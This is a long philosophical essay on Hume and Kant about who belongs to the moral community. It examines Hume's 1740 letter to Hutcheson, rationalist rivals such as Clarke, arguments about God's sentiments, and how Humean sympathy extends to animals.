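# Hume and Kant on who belongs to the moral community: human feeling or rational agency

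## Two questions about who belongs to morality

David Hume (1711–1776) and Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) disagreed about where morality comes from. Hume, a Scottish philosopher and historian, traced it to human nature, chiefly to the approval and disapproval people feel toward one another's characters. Kant, a Prussian philosopher, traced it to reason, which he thought humans share with any other rational beings there may be. Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, thinks this disagreement still dominates moral philosophy. The answer also affects who belongs to morality. If morality grows out of human feeling, it is unclear how, if at all, it applies to minds that do not feel as humans do. If it comes from reason, it includes every rational being, whatever its body or origin, and the doubtful cases are creatures that feel but do not reason.

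Suppose a visitor from another planet reasons as well as any human. It understands what a promise is, keeps the ones it makes, and can point out when someone else has broken one. But it has no feelings. It feels no pain, fear or affection, no warmth toward kindness and no disgust at cruelty. A dog, by contrast, feels pain and fear and is fond of its owner, but it has no moral principles and could not follow an argument about them. We can ask two questions about each of them. Can it make moral judgments of our conduct that we would have to take seriously? And can we wrong it?

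Most people would say that a dog cannot make moral judgments but can be wronged. A man who kicks a dog for fun wrongs it, and though the dog can bite him, it cannot accuse him of doing wrong. In *The Unity of the Moral Domain*, Fix gives the example of a cat. Fix can do right or wrong by the cat, but the cat can do neither by Fix. Human infants are temporarily in the same position. So a being that cannot judge may still have a claim to protection.

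The visitor is a harder case. Suppose it can judge us, and it correctly complains that we broke a promise to it. Did we wrong it? Nothing we did hurt, frightened or disappointed it. Someone who thinks the whole point of morality is to prevent suffering will say that we didn't, and that nobody can wrong the visitor even though it can judge us. Someone else will say that lying to the visitor or locking it up is wrong however little it minds. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* uses a distinction from the philosopher Warren Quinn that explains this disagreement. Part of morality concerns the welfare of others. Another part, which Quinn called the morality of respect, restrains us from interfering with rational agents who direct their own lives, even when they do so badly. If the morality of respect covers the visitor, we can wrong it without making it worse off.

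If moral judgment instead requires feeling, then the visitor only applies our rules, like a referee who doesn't care about the game. It still wouldn't follow that we may lock the visitor up.

David McNaughton (1991) distinguished the two questions in *The Importance of Being Human*, a reply to a paper in which Cora Diamond argued that the notion of a human being matters in its own right to ethics. McNaughton starts from Hume's letter to Francis Hutcheson of March 16, 1740, in which Hume feared that a morality of sentiment concerns only human life. McNaughton observes that this fear could be about which beings are able to share our moral point of view or about which beings we ought to care about. To separate these questions, he borrows a formula from Diamond with two blanks: "We xs assess together conduct and character" to the extent that it touches "ourselves and our fellow ys". Here x stands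 for those who judge and y for those whom the judges protect. If both are "rational beings", the visitor is a judge and is protected, while the dog is neither. If x is "human beings" and y is "creatures that can feel", the dog is protected but is not a judge, and the visitor is neither protected nor a judge.

McNaughton adds in a note that Hume's letter is about x. On this reading, Hume was not discussing whether only humans matter morally, though it is easy to read the letter as saying that only they do.

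Two words in Diamond's formula, "together" and "fellow", imply more than they seem to. "Together" implies that the xs can argue with one another and change one another's minds; McNaughton speaks of moral dialogue with non-human agents, if there are any. A visitor who condemned us by some code of its own would be assessing us, but not together with us. "Fellow" implies that we who judge are ys too, since the ys are our fellows. The formula therefore allows a y who is not an x, such as the dog, but not an x who is not a y, though the visitor was suggested as an example of one. Perhaps no such being is possible. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, doubts that there could be moral agents to whom we owe no consideration, except in a weak sense of "agent" that includes robots and corporations. Still, this is a substantive claim about morality, and we shouldn't settle it by a choice of words.

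A *moral agent* is a being that can make moral judgments, act on them, and answer to others for failing to. *Moral standing* is the status of a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, for example, an animal has such status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, regardless of the consequences for other beings. A guest who refrains from kicking a dog only because the owner would be upset is not treating the dog as having moral standing. An *object of moral concern* is a being whose interests or worth moral agents must take into account, whether or not it is a moral agent itself. The definition includes both interests and worth because philosophers disagree about which counts. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on welfare, weigh a creature's pleasures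 and pains. Others think some beings have a claim on us that no amount of welfare can override. The *moral community* consists of the beings who judge one another by shared moral standards, so a dog is outside it even if it has moral standing.

These definitions leave open whether moral agents and the objects of moral concern are the same beings. According to Haksar, Kantians think they are, since persons are the only agents and the only beings to whom we owe anything for their own sakes, while utilitarians extend consideration to everything that can feel. A philosopher who thinks the two groups coincide has to argue for it. Bernard Williams warned against theories that make the beneficiaries of morality "co-extensive with its agents", and Fix, who defends a Kantian view, treats the warning as a condition that any acceptable theory has to meet. The obvious problem with equating the two groups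 is that infants and adults with severe dementia are not moral agents, but hardly anyone would say that we cannot wrong them.

### What sentiment or reason might settle

A second confusion concerns the word "sentiment", which in Hume's moral theory means the feeling of approval or disapproval that a character or action arouses in a suitably placed observer. Someone who says that sentiment fixes morality might mean that it makes moral judgments *true*. On this view, cruelty is a vice because such observers disapprove of it, and it would not be one if they all felt otherwise. A more modest claim is that sentiment is how we *know* that cruelty is a vice. We learn this by feeling disapproval, much as we learn that a stove is hot by touching it, and the stove was hot before anyone touched it. A third claim is that feeling earns a being *protection*, but this refers to feeling in general, including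 pain and fear. A dog has these feelings, but it has no sentiments in Hume's sense because it does not approve or disapprove of anyone's character.

Philosophers who classify these theories usually divide them more finely. Kauppinen's *Sentimentalism* (2012) distinguishes a metaphysical thesis about what moral facts are, an epistemic thesis about how we know them, and two psychological claims: that emotions explain why we make the moral judgments we do, and that moral judgments consist of emotions or of beliefs about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, these theses are logically independent, as their different opponents show. Those who reject the metaphysical thesis think that moral facts hold whatever anyone feels, or that there are none, while those who reject the epistemic thesis think that we acquire moral knowledge by reasoning or intuition.

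Kauppinen's four theses rightly leave out who has protection, because the protection claim is independent of all of them. A utilitarian can conclude by argument that every creature with feelings counts, without supposing that anyone's approval makes this true. Someone who thinks that human approval makes moral judgments true can also include dogs, since humans approve of kindness to them.

The role of reason is ambiguous in the same way. Reason might make moral judgments true, which is close to Kant's view that the moral law comes from the rational will itself. Or it might only discover moral truths, as it discovers truths of arithmetic. Or having reason might be what entitles a being to protection, in which case we can wrong the visitor, but the dog's protection would need some other basis. Kant held both that reason is the source of the moral law and that rational nature is what we must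 respect. These are separate claims, and each needs its own argument. Someone could agree that the moral law binds the visitor and us alike, and also hold that it requires us to be kind to dogs.

### The dispute Hume and Kant inherited

Rationalists and moral sense theorists were already at odds when Hume began to write. Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher and clergyman, gave the Boyle lectures, a series meant to promote natural religion, in 1704 and 1705. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke* describes the second set, published in 1706, as an attempt to establish all fundamental moral truths. Clarke first argues, in CCEL's *Proposition I*, that things stand in eternal and necessary relations to one another, which make some ways of acting fitting and others not. It is fitter to save an innocent man's life when one can than to let him die, and Clarke thought this as plain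 as a proportion in geometry. God, who cannot make mistakes and has no passions to mislead him, always wills what is fitting. All "subordinate rational beings" ought to do the same, even apart from any command of God's and any hope of reward. Clarke's main target was Thomas Hobbes, whom he read as deriving every duty toward other people from agreements. Clarke replied that if mutual destruction is bad enough to make an agreement against it reasonable, it was already unreasonable before anybody agreed to anything. So God, humans and the visitor all answer to one standard. Clarke also counts it among the things fit in themselves that God should act for the good of "the whole creation", so the standard does not benefit rational beings alone.

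Hutcheson (1694–1746), who became professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, thought that human beings had a quicker moral guide than deduction. In the preface to his *Inquiry* into beauty and virtue (4th ed.; Faded Page 2010), he says that very few people could have worked out by long chains of reasoning which actions are to their advantage on the whole. He concludes that God has given them a moral sense, a natural disposition to approve certain "Affections, Actions, or Characters of rational Agents", which works about as fast as the sensations that protect our bodies. Like taste, it does not depend on the will. Kauppinen reports two of Hutcheson's arguments for this view. Against those who reduced approval to self-interest, Hutcheson pointed out that we admire the courage of our enemies and the good deeds of people long dead. Against the rationalists, he argued that we can use reason to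 work out how to get what we want, but not which ultimate ends to have. On his account, the moral sense is natural to *men*. Any intelligent being could perceive Clarke's fitnesses, but it is less obvious who besides human beings would have a moral sense.

In "Of the General Principles of Morals", the first section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a dispute about whether morals come from reason or sentiment, whether we know them by argument or by an immediate feeling, and whether they are the same for every rational being or depend, like the perception of beauty, on the constitution of the human species. He treats these questions as though answering one would settle the others. None of them is about whom we ought to protect. Hume suspected that both sides were partly right. In his view, reasoning has to establish the facts and draw the distinctions,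 but the final verdict probably depends on a feeling "which nature has made universal in the whole species".

Hume wanted to explain personal merit, by which he meant all the qualities of mind that make someone an object of esteem or contempt. He proposed to collect the qualities that people praise and those they blame, and to find out what each group has in common. He regarded this as a question of fact, to be answered from experience. His evidence would be what a person finds on looking into "his own breast", together with ordinary language, since every language has words for praising and disparaging people. All of this is evidence about human beings, so a theory built on it could be entirely correct and still not apply to the visitor.

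Kant's early views were fairly close to Hutcheson's. As *Kant and Hume on Morality* recounts, he told prospective students in 1765 that Shaftesbury, Hutcheson and Hume had come farthest in the search for the first principles of morality, though their attempts were defective. By the end of the decade he had decided that no theory of this kind could account for obligation. He wanted to explain a requirement that holds no matter what one wants or feels, like the requirement not to make a lying promise even when the lie would be useful. Observation can show how people behave, but Kant thought it could not show that anyone *must* behave in a certain way, so he looked for a principle that reason could establish without relying on experience.

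Hume's and Kant's different starting points do much to settle who can make moral judgments. Kant sets out to explain a command with no conditions attached, which is hard to limit to one species, while Hume sets out to explain what people esteem in each other, which is hard to extend beyond humans. The starting points settle much less about whom the judgments concern. Hume could count kindness to a dog as a merit, and we can know that Kant's law binds the visitor without knowing how the visitor should treat the dog.

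## Hume's argument that a morality of sentiment concerns only human life

On 16 March 1740, Hume wrote to Hutcheson, who was advising him as he prepared the third volume of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, on morals. He asked for an introduction to the bookseller Thomas Longman, who published the volume later that year, and for Hutcheson's opinion on "a point of prudence". Hume had written that when you call an action vicious, you mean only that the particular constitution of your nature makes you feel blame when you contemplate it. He compared vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which philosophers of the time took to be perceptions in the mind and not qualities of objects. He asked Hutcheson whether this was "laid a little too strong".

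He then explained what troubled him, in a passage that John Hill Burton printed in full in his life of Hume, now on Project Gutenberg. Hume wished from his heart that he could avoid concluding that morality "regards only human nature and human life", since in Hutcheson's opinion as well as his own, sentiment alone determines it. If reason determined morality, he argued, it would be the same for all rational beings, but only experience can assure us that the sentiments are the same. He asked what experience we have of superior beings, such as God or angels, and how we can ascribe any sentiments to them at all. These beings, he wrote, implanted our sentiments in us for the conduct of life, as they did our bodily sensations, which they do not have themselves.

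With one missing step filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. Sentiment alone determines morality.
2. So a being shares in morality only if it has the sentiments that determine it.
3. Only experience can assure us that another being has the same sentiments as we do.
4. We have no experience of superior beings.
5. So nothing assures us that superior beings have our moral sentiments.
6. Moreover, they gave us these sentiments to guide our lives, as they gave us bodily sensations, which they lack.
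7. So morality concerns only human nature and human life.

Hume leaves out the second step, which is less obvious than it looks. Colours depend on how human eyes work, yet a tomato is still red when the only animal present is a colour-blind dog. In the same way, human sentiment might make cruelty a vice wherever it occurs, even among beings who feel nothing about it. Such beings could not see the vice for themselves or join us in condemning it. So the second step is plausible as a claim about who can take part in moral judgment, but doubtful as a claim about which beings our judgments can describe.

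This supports McNaughton's point that Hume is asking who shares our morality, not whom it protects. Every sentence of the argument concerns who has certain sentiments. Hume never mentions animals. The only outsiders he considers are God and other superior beings, and people in 1740 did not worry about whether morality protected God.

### The words usually cut

Philosophers who quote this passage often omit the sentences between "human life" and the sentence about reason. In them, Hume tells Hutcheson that people have often raised this conclusion as an objection to Hutcheson's views, and that its consequences are "very momentous". He says many readers would like Hutcheson to consider the point more fully if he revises his books, provided he thinks that "the truth lies on the popular side". Otherwise, Hume says, common prudence and Hutcheson's character and situation forbid him to discuss it.

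Hume knew that Hutcheson's critics were already using this argument as an objection. They held that a theory on which God does not share our morality must be wrong. Hume accepts that God does not share our morality and keeps the theory.

The consequences seemed momentous because Hutcheson thought that piety consisted largely in love, esteem and trust toward a morally excellent God. If God has no moral sentiments, or has sentiments unlike ours, it is unclear what we mean when we call him good, and we have no reason to expect him to reward the people we admire.

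Saying so was also dangerous. In an earlier letter, Hume had told Hutcheson that a man's character does not depend on his philosophical speculations unless he is a clergyman or teaches the young. Hutcheson, a professor, taught the young. Hume was careful for his own sake too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Religion*, most scholars now accept that he removed almost everything about religion from the *Treatise* to avoid giving offence. Dorothy Coleman, in a note to her edition of Hume, reports that four years after the later letter, the two men's disagreements about religion led Hutcheson to oppose Hume's candidacy for a post at Edinburgh.

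We can't tell how heartfelt Hume's wish was. His advice to keep quiet makes sense only if he suspected that the unpopular answer was true. But he did soften the passage he had asked about. In the printed *Treatise*, the "mighty advancement" that his discovery had brought to the speculative sciences became a "considerable" one. He also changed "the particular constitution of your nature" to "the constitution of your nature", dropping the word that most suggested that other natures might be different.

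### God and bodily sensations

Most of Hume's argument concerns what we don't know about superior beings, but his comparison of moral sentiments with bodily sensations gives a reason to think that such beings really do lack our sentiments. Hunger and pain keep a body alive, so a being without a body has no use for them. Likewise, if approval and blame exist to help human beings live their lives, God has no use for them. Hutcheson had little ground to object to the comparison, because he had himself likened the moral sense to the sensations that protect our bodies.

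Hume is not entitled to this argument, though. He has just said that we have no experience of superior beings, yet now he tells us what they gave us, why they gave it and what they lack. The argument can only work for someone who already believes these things, as Hutcheson did. Even then it isn't strong, because a being that never needs to be honest might still admire honesty in us. Aristotle thought the gods had no need of that sort of virtue, and found it absurd to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits.

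### Whether reason would do any better

In the letter, Hume leaves the rationalists an apparent advantage, since if reason determined morality, God and the visitor from another planet would automatically share it with us. He tries to remove this advantage in the first section of the *Treatise*'s book on morals. His target there is recognisably Clarke's view that the same eternal "fitnesses" bind every rational being, even God.

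Hume thinks that reason can only compare ideas and infer matters of fact, so it would have to discover that an act was wicked in one of these two ways. His opponents said that morality could be as certain as geometry, but only relations between ideas can be that certain. Hume counts four such relations: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions of quantity or number. All four hold between stones and trees as well as between people, so if wickedness consisted in them, a stone could be wicked. He adds that if his opponents have some other relation in mind, they should say what it is, since he can't refute a system that nobody has explained.

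Hume illustrates the point with an oak that drops a seed. A sapling springs up beneath the oak, grows taller than it and kills it. The sapling has destroyed the tree that caused it to exist, so it stands in the same relations to the oak as a child who murders his parent does to his victim. Yet everyone is horrified by the murder, while nobody blames the sapling. Hume concludes that the wickedness cannot consist in these relations, and that we do not detect it by discovering them.

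The natural reply is that the sapling had no choice. Hume answers that the murderer's will is only the *cause* of what happens, as the laws of matter are in the case of the tree, and that different causes can produce the same relations. This answer is too quick, given what Hume says in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. There he uses the example again, comparing the young tree to Nero, who had his mother Agrippina killed. A few paragraphs earlier, he explains that we judge Nero differently from Oedipus because Nero knew who Agrippina was, while Oedipus did not know that the man he killed was his father. Knowing who your victim is seems to be a relation to the victim, and one that the sapling lacks. The rationalist can say that Hume made the two cases look alike by leaving out the relation that matters.

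Hume has a better answer in the same appendix. Once we know every fact and relation, including what Nero knew, we have nothing left to work out by reason, but we still have not condemned Nero. Hume thinks we have to feel something to condemn him.

His other example avoids the problem of choice, because animals have senses, appetites and wills. Incest between human beings is a crime, but the same act and relations between animals "have not the smallest moral turpitude". Hume rejects as circular the reply that animals are innocent because they lack the reason to see that incest is wrong. Reason can only perceive a wrong that is already there, so if the wrong consisted in the relations, animals would be guilty of it too, even if they didn't know it. On the rationalist's theory, then, every animal would be capable of the same virtues and vices as we are.

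A rationalist could answer that understanding sometimes helps to make an act wrong, rather than just revealing that it is. A two-year-old who walks off with another child's toy is not stealing, because stealing requires some understanding of what it means for a thing to belong to someone. Hume rules out this answer by insisting that reason "must find" our duties "and can never produce them". Kant would later hold that reason does produce the moral law, and that feelings could not be its basis because they might have been different.

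Hume's remaining objection is that even if there were eternal fitnesses, and every rational being could see them, they would not necessarily govern every rational being's conduct, because "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." Whether seeing a fitness moves the will is a question of cause and effect. Hume thinks we learn about causes and effects only from experience, and must not extend our conclusions beyond it. We therefore cannot prove that the fitnesses would move God, an angel, or anyone else whose mind we have never observed.

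Here the letter's premise about experience counts against a morality of reason, which cannot assure us that God acts as reason recommends, just as a morality of sentiment cannot assure us that God feels as we do. Clarke might reply that he inferred God's conduct from God's perfection, not from experience. But that assumes that a mind free of error and passion will do what it sees to be fitting, which Hume says nobody can know without observing such minds. Clarke's better defence is that an obligation can hold even if it motivates nobody, as a debtor who feels no inclination to pay still owes the money. If so, Hume has shown at most that we cannot predict how superior beings will behave, not that the fitnesses fail to bind them.

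Hume ends the first appendix of the *Enquiry* by comparing reason with taste, his name here for the faculty that feels beauty and virtue. The standard of reason rests on the nature of things, and even God's will cannot change it. The standard of taste arises from "the internal frame and constitution of animals", and so comes ultimately from the will of God, who gave each being its own nature. This does not imply that God judges by the moral standard he gave us.

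Earlier in the appendix, Hume remarks that Euclid explained all the qualities of the circle without mentioning its beauty, which is only the effect the figure has on a mind with the right structure. Our visitor might know all of Euclid and find no circle beautiful. It might also know everything about the murder of Agrippina, and understand that humans call it a crime, without feeling the blame that in Hume's view makes it one.

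But Hume writes of the constitution of "animals", not of human beings. If our moral standard depends on how we are made, a creature made differently may well have a different standard or none, but any creature like us in the relevant respects would share ours. Whether any such nonhuman creature exists is a matter of fact.

### Why experience reaches dogs but not gods

When Hume appeals to experience in the letter, he must mean that we have none from which we could *infer* what superior beings feel. We never feel another person's feelings, so if "experience" meant direct acquaintance with someone else's mind, his argument would exclude God and everyone else except the person making it.

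Hume explains how such inferences work in the *Treatise*'s section on the reason of animals. We know from our own case that when we seek pleasure, avoid pain and look after ourselves, we are adapting means to ends. We see other creatures do similar things in millions of instances, and we come to believe that these actions have similar causes. Because animals' outward actions resemble our own, "we judge their internal likewise to resemble ours". In Hume's view, a dog that hears anger in its master's voice and expects a beating is reasoning from past experience, just as a person would. He thinks no truth is more evident than that animals think and reason.

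Physical similarity strengthens the inference. In a later section, on pride and humility in animals, Hume compares his method to that of anatomists, who draw conclusions about human bodies from experiments on animals. He argues that where the parts have the same structure and work in the same way, the causes cannot be different. He finds pride in a peacock's strut and in the way nightingales compete at singing. In the *Enquiry* he says animals are capable of kindness to their own species and to ours.

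The likeness between animal and human behavior also limits what we may infer about animals. Hume says that animals have little or no sense of virtue and vice. A dog may love its owner and fear strangers, but nothing it does resembles condemning a cruel master who lives three streets away. So we can use Hume's method to infer a good deal about what dogs feel, but not that they make moral judgments.

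God has no body that we can compare with ours and no behaviour that we recognise from our own case. A speaker in Hume's *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) says that we know God only by his productions, and that he is a single being who belongs to no species or genus. When a dog whimpers, we can infer that it is in pain because we have cried out in pain ourselves and have watched other creatures do so. None of us has ever made a world or known anyone who did, so we cannot infer in the same way from a world's existence what its maker feels. We have even less evidence about angels, since we know of nothing that they produced.

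Hume returned to the subject in the *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*. Millican says in the introduction to his online text that Hume wrote most of the work in 1751 and 1752 and was still revising it shortly before his death in 1776. His friends had dissuaded him from publishing it in his lifetime. Of the three main speakers, Cleanthes argues from the order of nature to a designer with a mind like ours. Demea, who is orthodox, thinks God is beyond our understanding. Philo is a sceptic, and readers usually take him to be closest to Hume.

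The pious Demea, however, comes closest to what Hume wrote in the letter. In Part 3 he says that gratitude, resentment, love, friendship, approval, blame, pity and envy all plainly refer to the situation of human beings and serve to keep such beings alive and active, so it is unreasonable to ascribe them to God. Hume had made the same point to Hutcheson about sentiments and bodily sensations, and Demea now includes approval and blame by name. Demea means his denial that God has these feelings as a mark of reverence. Cleanthes objects in Part 11 that if we abandon all human analogy we abandon all religion, because we no longer have any idea of what we worship.

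In Part 10, Philo points out that an all-powerful God would get whatever he wills, yet neither humans nor other animals are happy. So God does not will their happiness, and Philo asks in what respect God's benevolence and mercy resemble ours. In Part 11, Hume has him consider whether the causes of the universe are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, divided between good and malice, or neither good nor malicious. A mixture of good and evil cannot prove that its causes are purely good or purely malicious, and the steadiness of the laws of nature is evidence against a struggle between the two. Philo concludes that the fourth possibility is by far the most probable. He extends this conclusion to morality, arguing that we have no more reason to think that God's rectitude resembles human rectitude than that his benevolence resembles ours. If anything, he thinks we have more reason to deny God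 "moral sentiments, such as we feel them", since many people think that vice outweighs virtue by more than suffering outweighs happiness.

At this point Demea realises that his ally Philo is no friend of religion. Cleanthes tells him that Philo has been making fun of them both.

### What ignorance proves

Even if Hume is right that we have no idea what superior beings feel, it does not follow that they lack our morality. They may feel exactly as we do, and we would have no way of finding out. Similarly, all the biology we have comes from life on Earth, but that does not show that there is no life elsewhere, or that any such life has nothing in common with ours. Apart from the comparison with bodily sensations, the letter shows only that we cannot say whether morality extends beyond human beings.

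Philo makes a similar distinction. In Part 11 he allows that all the misery in the world may be consistent with a good God, for reasons we are too limited to understand. He denies only that we can infer a good God from such a world, because we can draw inferences only from what we know. By the same rule, we can't infer that God *lacks* moral sentiments merely because we have no evidence that he has them.

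Hume could accept this and weaken his conclusion to the claim that the only morality we know of is human morality. That would still be significant, because nobody could then settle a moral question by appealing to what God approves of, or claim to know that the angels agree with us. It also suits Hume's method, since the moral judges he had observed were all human. But the weaker claim is about the limits of our evidence, while "morality concerns only human life" sounds like a claim about morality itself.

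To reach the stronger conclusion that morality concerns only human life, Hume needs a positive reason to think that superior beings lack our sentiments. Demea's reason is that our sentiments exist to serve creatures in our situation. That may explain why we have them, but other beings could have them for a different reason. Philo's evidence is better because it comes from the world that God is supposed to have made, and a maker who felt about cruelty as we do would presumably have allowed less of it. However, this evidence bears only on the maker of the universe, not on angels, who on the usual view did not make it, or on visitors from other planets.

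The argument leaves the question open for such beings, and evidence could answer it. Hume's premises give no weight to belonging to the human species. Humans are in the moral community because they have certain sentiments and we have grounds for believing that they do. Suppose a different visitor showed distress at cruelty to strangers and indignation at the ingratitude of people it had never met. We should then follow the rule Hume applies to dogs and ascribe to it the sentiments we would have if we behaved that way, and it would share our morality as far as those sentiments went. It is hard to say how much evidence we would need, especially if its body was nothing like ours.

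If sharing in morality requires having moral sentiments, a human being who had none would also be outside the moral community. Hume did not believe there were any such people. In the *Enquiry* he says that however insensible a man is, "he must often be touched with the images of right and wrong". He also says that Nero had to harden himself against such sentiments, which implies that Nero once had them. But these are empirical claims, and by his own method Hume would have to give them up if experience contradicted them.

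We can still judge beings that do not judge as we do. In the *Enquiry* Hume defines virtue as any mental action or quality that gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". This definition requires the spectator to have the right kind of feelings, but not the owner of the quality. If an angel rescued a drowning child because it wanted the child to live, we would approve of its kindness, even if the angel never approved of anything. So even on Hume's theory, superior beings could be good by our standards, provided we could know what was in their minds.

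### Hutcheson's benevolent God

Hutcheson thought we did have a way. In the *Inquiry* he admits that he often assumes God to be morally good, but says his account of the moral sense does not rest on this assumption. He has no strict proof of God's goodness, but thinks it very probable because the whole frame of nature seems designed for the good of its inhabitants. He counts the moral sense among the strongest evidence.

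His reasoning starts from the thought that God could have given us a moral sense that approved of cruelty and fraud. We would still have cared about our own welfare, and we would have realized on reflection that we do best among kind and honest people. So we would have been torn between what was good for us and what we admired, and miserable whichever we chose. A God who wanted us to be happy would instead give us a moral sense that approves of benevolence, which is the kind we have.

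The letter does not refute this argument. Hutcheson can agree with Hume that superior beings may give us feelings they don't have themselves. Our moral sense might still be evidence that God wants us to be happy, even if God never feels approval or blame. The comparison with bodily sensations even helps Hutcheson. Hunger gets us to eat before we starve, which is what we would expect from a maker who cared about us but never felt hungry.

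Hume might answer that wanting others to be happy is a sentiment, and that he has already asked how we can ascribe any sentiments to superior beings. But Hutcheson offers an answer to that question. He says we infer God's benevolence from its effects, much as Hume infers a dog's fear from its behaviour. To reject this inference, Hume has to show either that it is of the wrong kind or that the effects are evidence against God's benevolence.

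In his later works, Hume raises two objections to inferring a kind God from our moral sense. The first is that God belongs to no species, so we have no other makers of worlds to compare him with. Applied consistently, this would rule out inferring anything about a designer's mind, not only that it was kind. The second, Philo's appeal to evil, is harder for Hutcheson to answer because it accepts his way of reasoning from the world to its designer. Philo asks us to imagine a house in which every room is inconvenient and the windows, doors and stairs produce only noise, confusion, darkness and extremes of heat and cold. We would blame the architect, even if he could prove that altering any single door would make things worse. The moral sense is like one comfortable room in this house. It is some evidence of a considerate designer, but we have to weigh it against pain, disease and everything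 else in the world. Hutcheson believed that such evils were unavoidable side effects of a system that did far more good than harm. Philo allows that this may be so, but asks how anyone could infer it from the world we observe.

Even if Hutcheson won this argument, he would have shown only that God wants his creatures to be happy, which is a quality we approve of. He would not have shown that God shares our morality in the sense the letter is about, because God might not approve of that quality himself, or feel anything like what we feel towards a generous man and a treacherous one.

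## Whom Hume's sympathy and justice protect

In his letter to Hutcheson, Hume was asking who shares our moral sentiments. Whom those sentiments protect depends on how one creature's feelings come to matter to another, which Hume explains by *sympathy*. He uses the word for the process by which a belief about another creature's feeling turns into a similar feeling in oneself, not for pity or kindness. He says a cheerful face makes him serene and a sorrowful one "throws a sudden damp" on him, and he thinks people catch hatred, courage and even opinions from one another in the same way.

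### How we catch a feeling

Suppose you visit a blacksmith whose apprentice burnt his hand that morning. The smith has told the boy to stop complaining and keep hammering. *Of the love of fame*, a section of Hume's *Treatise*, explains how you could come to share the boy's distress. You see him wince whenever the hammer lands, infer that he is in pain, and form an idea of what he feels. So far you have only a belief, which doesn't upset you by itself. Then the idea grows livelier until it becomes what Hume calls an impression, something you feel and don't just think about, and you are distressed too.

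The last step needs explaining, because most of our beliefs about other people's pain don't hurt. Hume holds that ideas are copies of impressions and differ from them only in "force and vivacity", so an idea of distress becomes real distress if it gains enough vivacity. He thinks the vivacity comes from your awareness of yourself, which is always present and livelier than your awareness of anything else. Whatever you connect with yourself takes on some of this vivacity. You connect the boy with yourself because he is right in front of you and because he resembles you. He has hands like yours, and you know what it is to burn one. A common language or country, family ties and long acquaintance also strengthen the connection.

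As evidence, Hume points out that men of good family who lose their money often go away to do menial work among strangers. The strangers look down on them too, but this hurts less than the contempt of relations who live nearby. Hume argues that if we disliked contempt by a simple instinct, it would not matter whose contempt it was.

Sympathy can also start from the causes of a feeling instead of its effects. In a later section, *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume imagines watching the preparations for surgery, which was then done without anaesthetic. Seeing the bandages laid out and the irons heated would fill him with pity and terror before the operation began. He allows that imagination can produce bodily pain, but he thinks that emotions pass between people much more readily.

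### Judging the smith fairly

In Hume's theory, moral judgments concern character, so your distress at the boy's pain is not yet one. When you contemplate the smith's hardness, you sympathise with the boy who suffers from it, and the resulting uneasiness is your disapproval of that hardness.

Hume notes that we sympathise more with people near us than with people far away, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we approve of the same qualities "in China as in England". He sees a difficulty here, because if our sympathy varies while our esteem stays the same, it seems that esteem can't come from sympathy. You would feel much less if you had only read about the smith, and he had lived in China two hundred years ago. If he were your brother, or were making you a gate at a very good price, you might see things his way. But you would not call his hardness a vice in one of these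 cases and not in the others.

Hume replies that we correct for our position. If each of us described people only as they appeared from where we stood, we would constantly contradict one another, and ourselves whenever we moved. So we "fix on some steady and general points of view". We set aside our own interests and personal ties, and sympathise with those who deal with the person we are judging. To judge the smith, wherever he lives, we consider how he affects his apprentice, his family and his customers. Hume compares this to judging a beautiful face, which gives us less pleasure at twenty paces but which we don't call less beautiful. Hume may love his diligent servant more than he loves Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, but he doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man.

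Hume admits that we sometimes correct only our language, because our feelings are too stubborn to follow. He also says that people seldom love heartily what is far away and does them no good. So people may agree that the Chinese smith is as cruel as the one next door and still protect only the boy next door.

### Sympathy with animals

The smith might instead make a lame horse pull a heavy cart while it limps and flinches at every step. You infer that it is in pain, which is how Hume thinks we always learn what animals feel. The horse resembles you less than the apprentice does, but its legs can go lame, as yours can, and it flinches as you would. So the idea of its pain can become distress in you, though perhaps weaker distress than you would feel for the apprentice.

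In *Humean Nature*, Carter (2000) argues that for us to sympathise with a creature, it must resemble us, as an animal does when we can read fear in its eyes. It must also be open to the sort of injury we could suffer, and squeal or squirm when injured. Carter was arguing against J. Baird Callicott, who had tried to base an ethic of whole ecosystems on Hume's talk of affection for society. Soil and water don't cry out when damaged, so any duty to protect a river on Hume's account is for the sake of creatures that can feel.

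Hume says in the *Treatise* that our concern extends beyond our own species. He says this while considering whether a general love of human beings could be the natural motive for repaying a loan to a stranger. He answers that there is no such passion as "the love of mankind, merely as such". We love people for their qualities, for what they have done for us, or because of some relation they have to us. He grants that the happiness or misery of any human being affects us to some extent when it is near us and vividly presented, but he says the same of any "sensible" creature, meaning any creature that can feel. He attributes this concern to sympathy, and since it extends to other species, he concludes that it is no evidence of a special love for our own.

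Hume adds a comparison with love between the sexes, which makes us respond more warmly to a person's beauty, wit or kindness than we otherwise would. If we also had a universal love of human beings, it should have the same effect, and a good quality in a stranger would cause more love than an equally bad quality would cause hatred. He thinks we find the opposite in experience.

In one passage, Hume says that our concern extends to animals and denies that we feel affection for anyone merely because they are human. We sympathise more easily with human beings because they are like us, but likeness is a matter of degree.

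Elsewhere Hume can sound as if he had only human beings in mind. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, collects places where Hume describes humanity, his name for concern for the welfare of others, as a friendship for humankind or a tendency to promote the interests of our species. Zagorac still concludes that Hume's humanity extends to animals, because Hume makes them objects of our compassion and kindness. That seems right, since Hume was mostly writing about how people treat each other, and his descriptions of humanity in those cases need not exclude animals.

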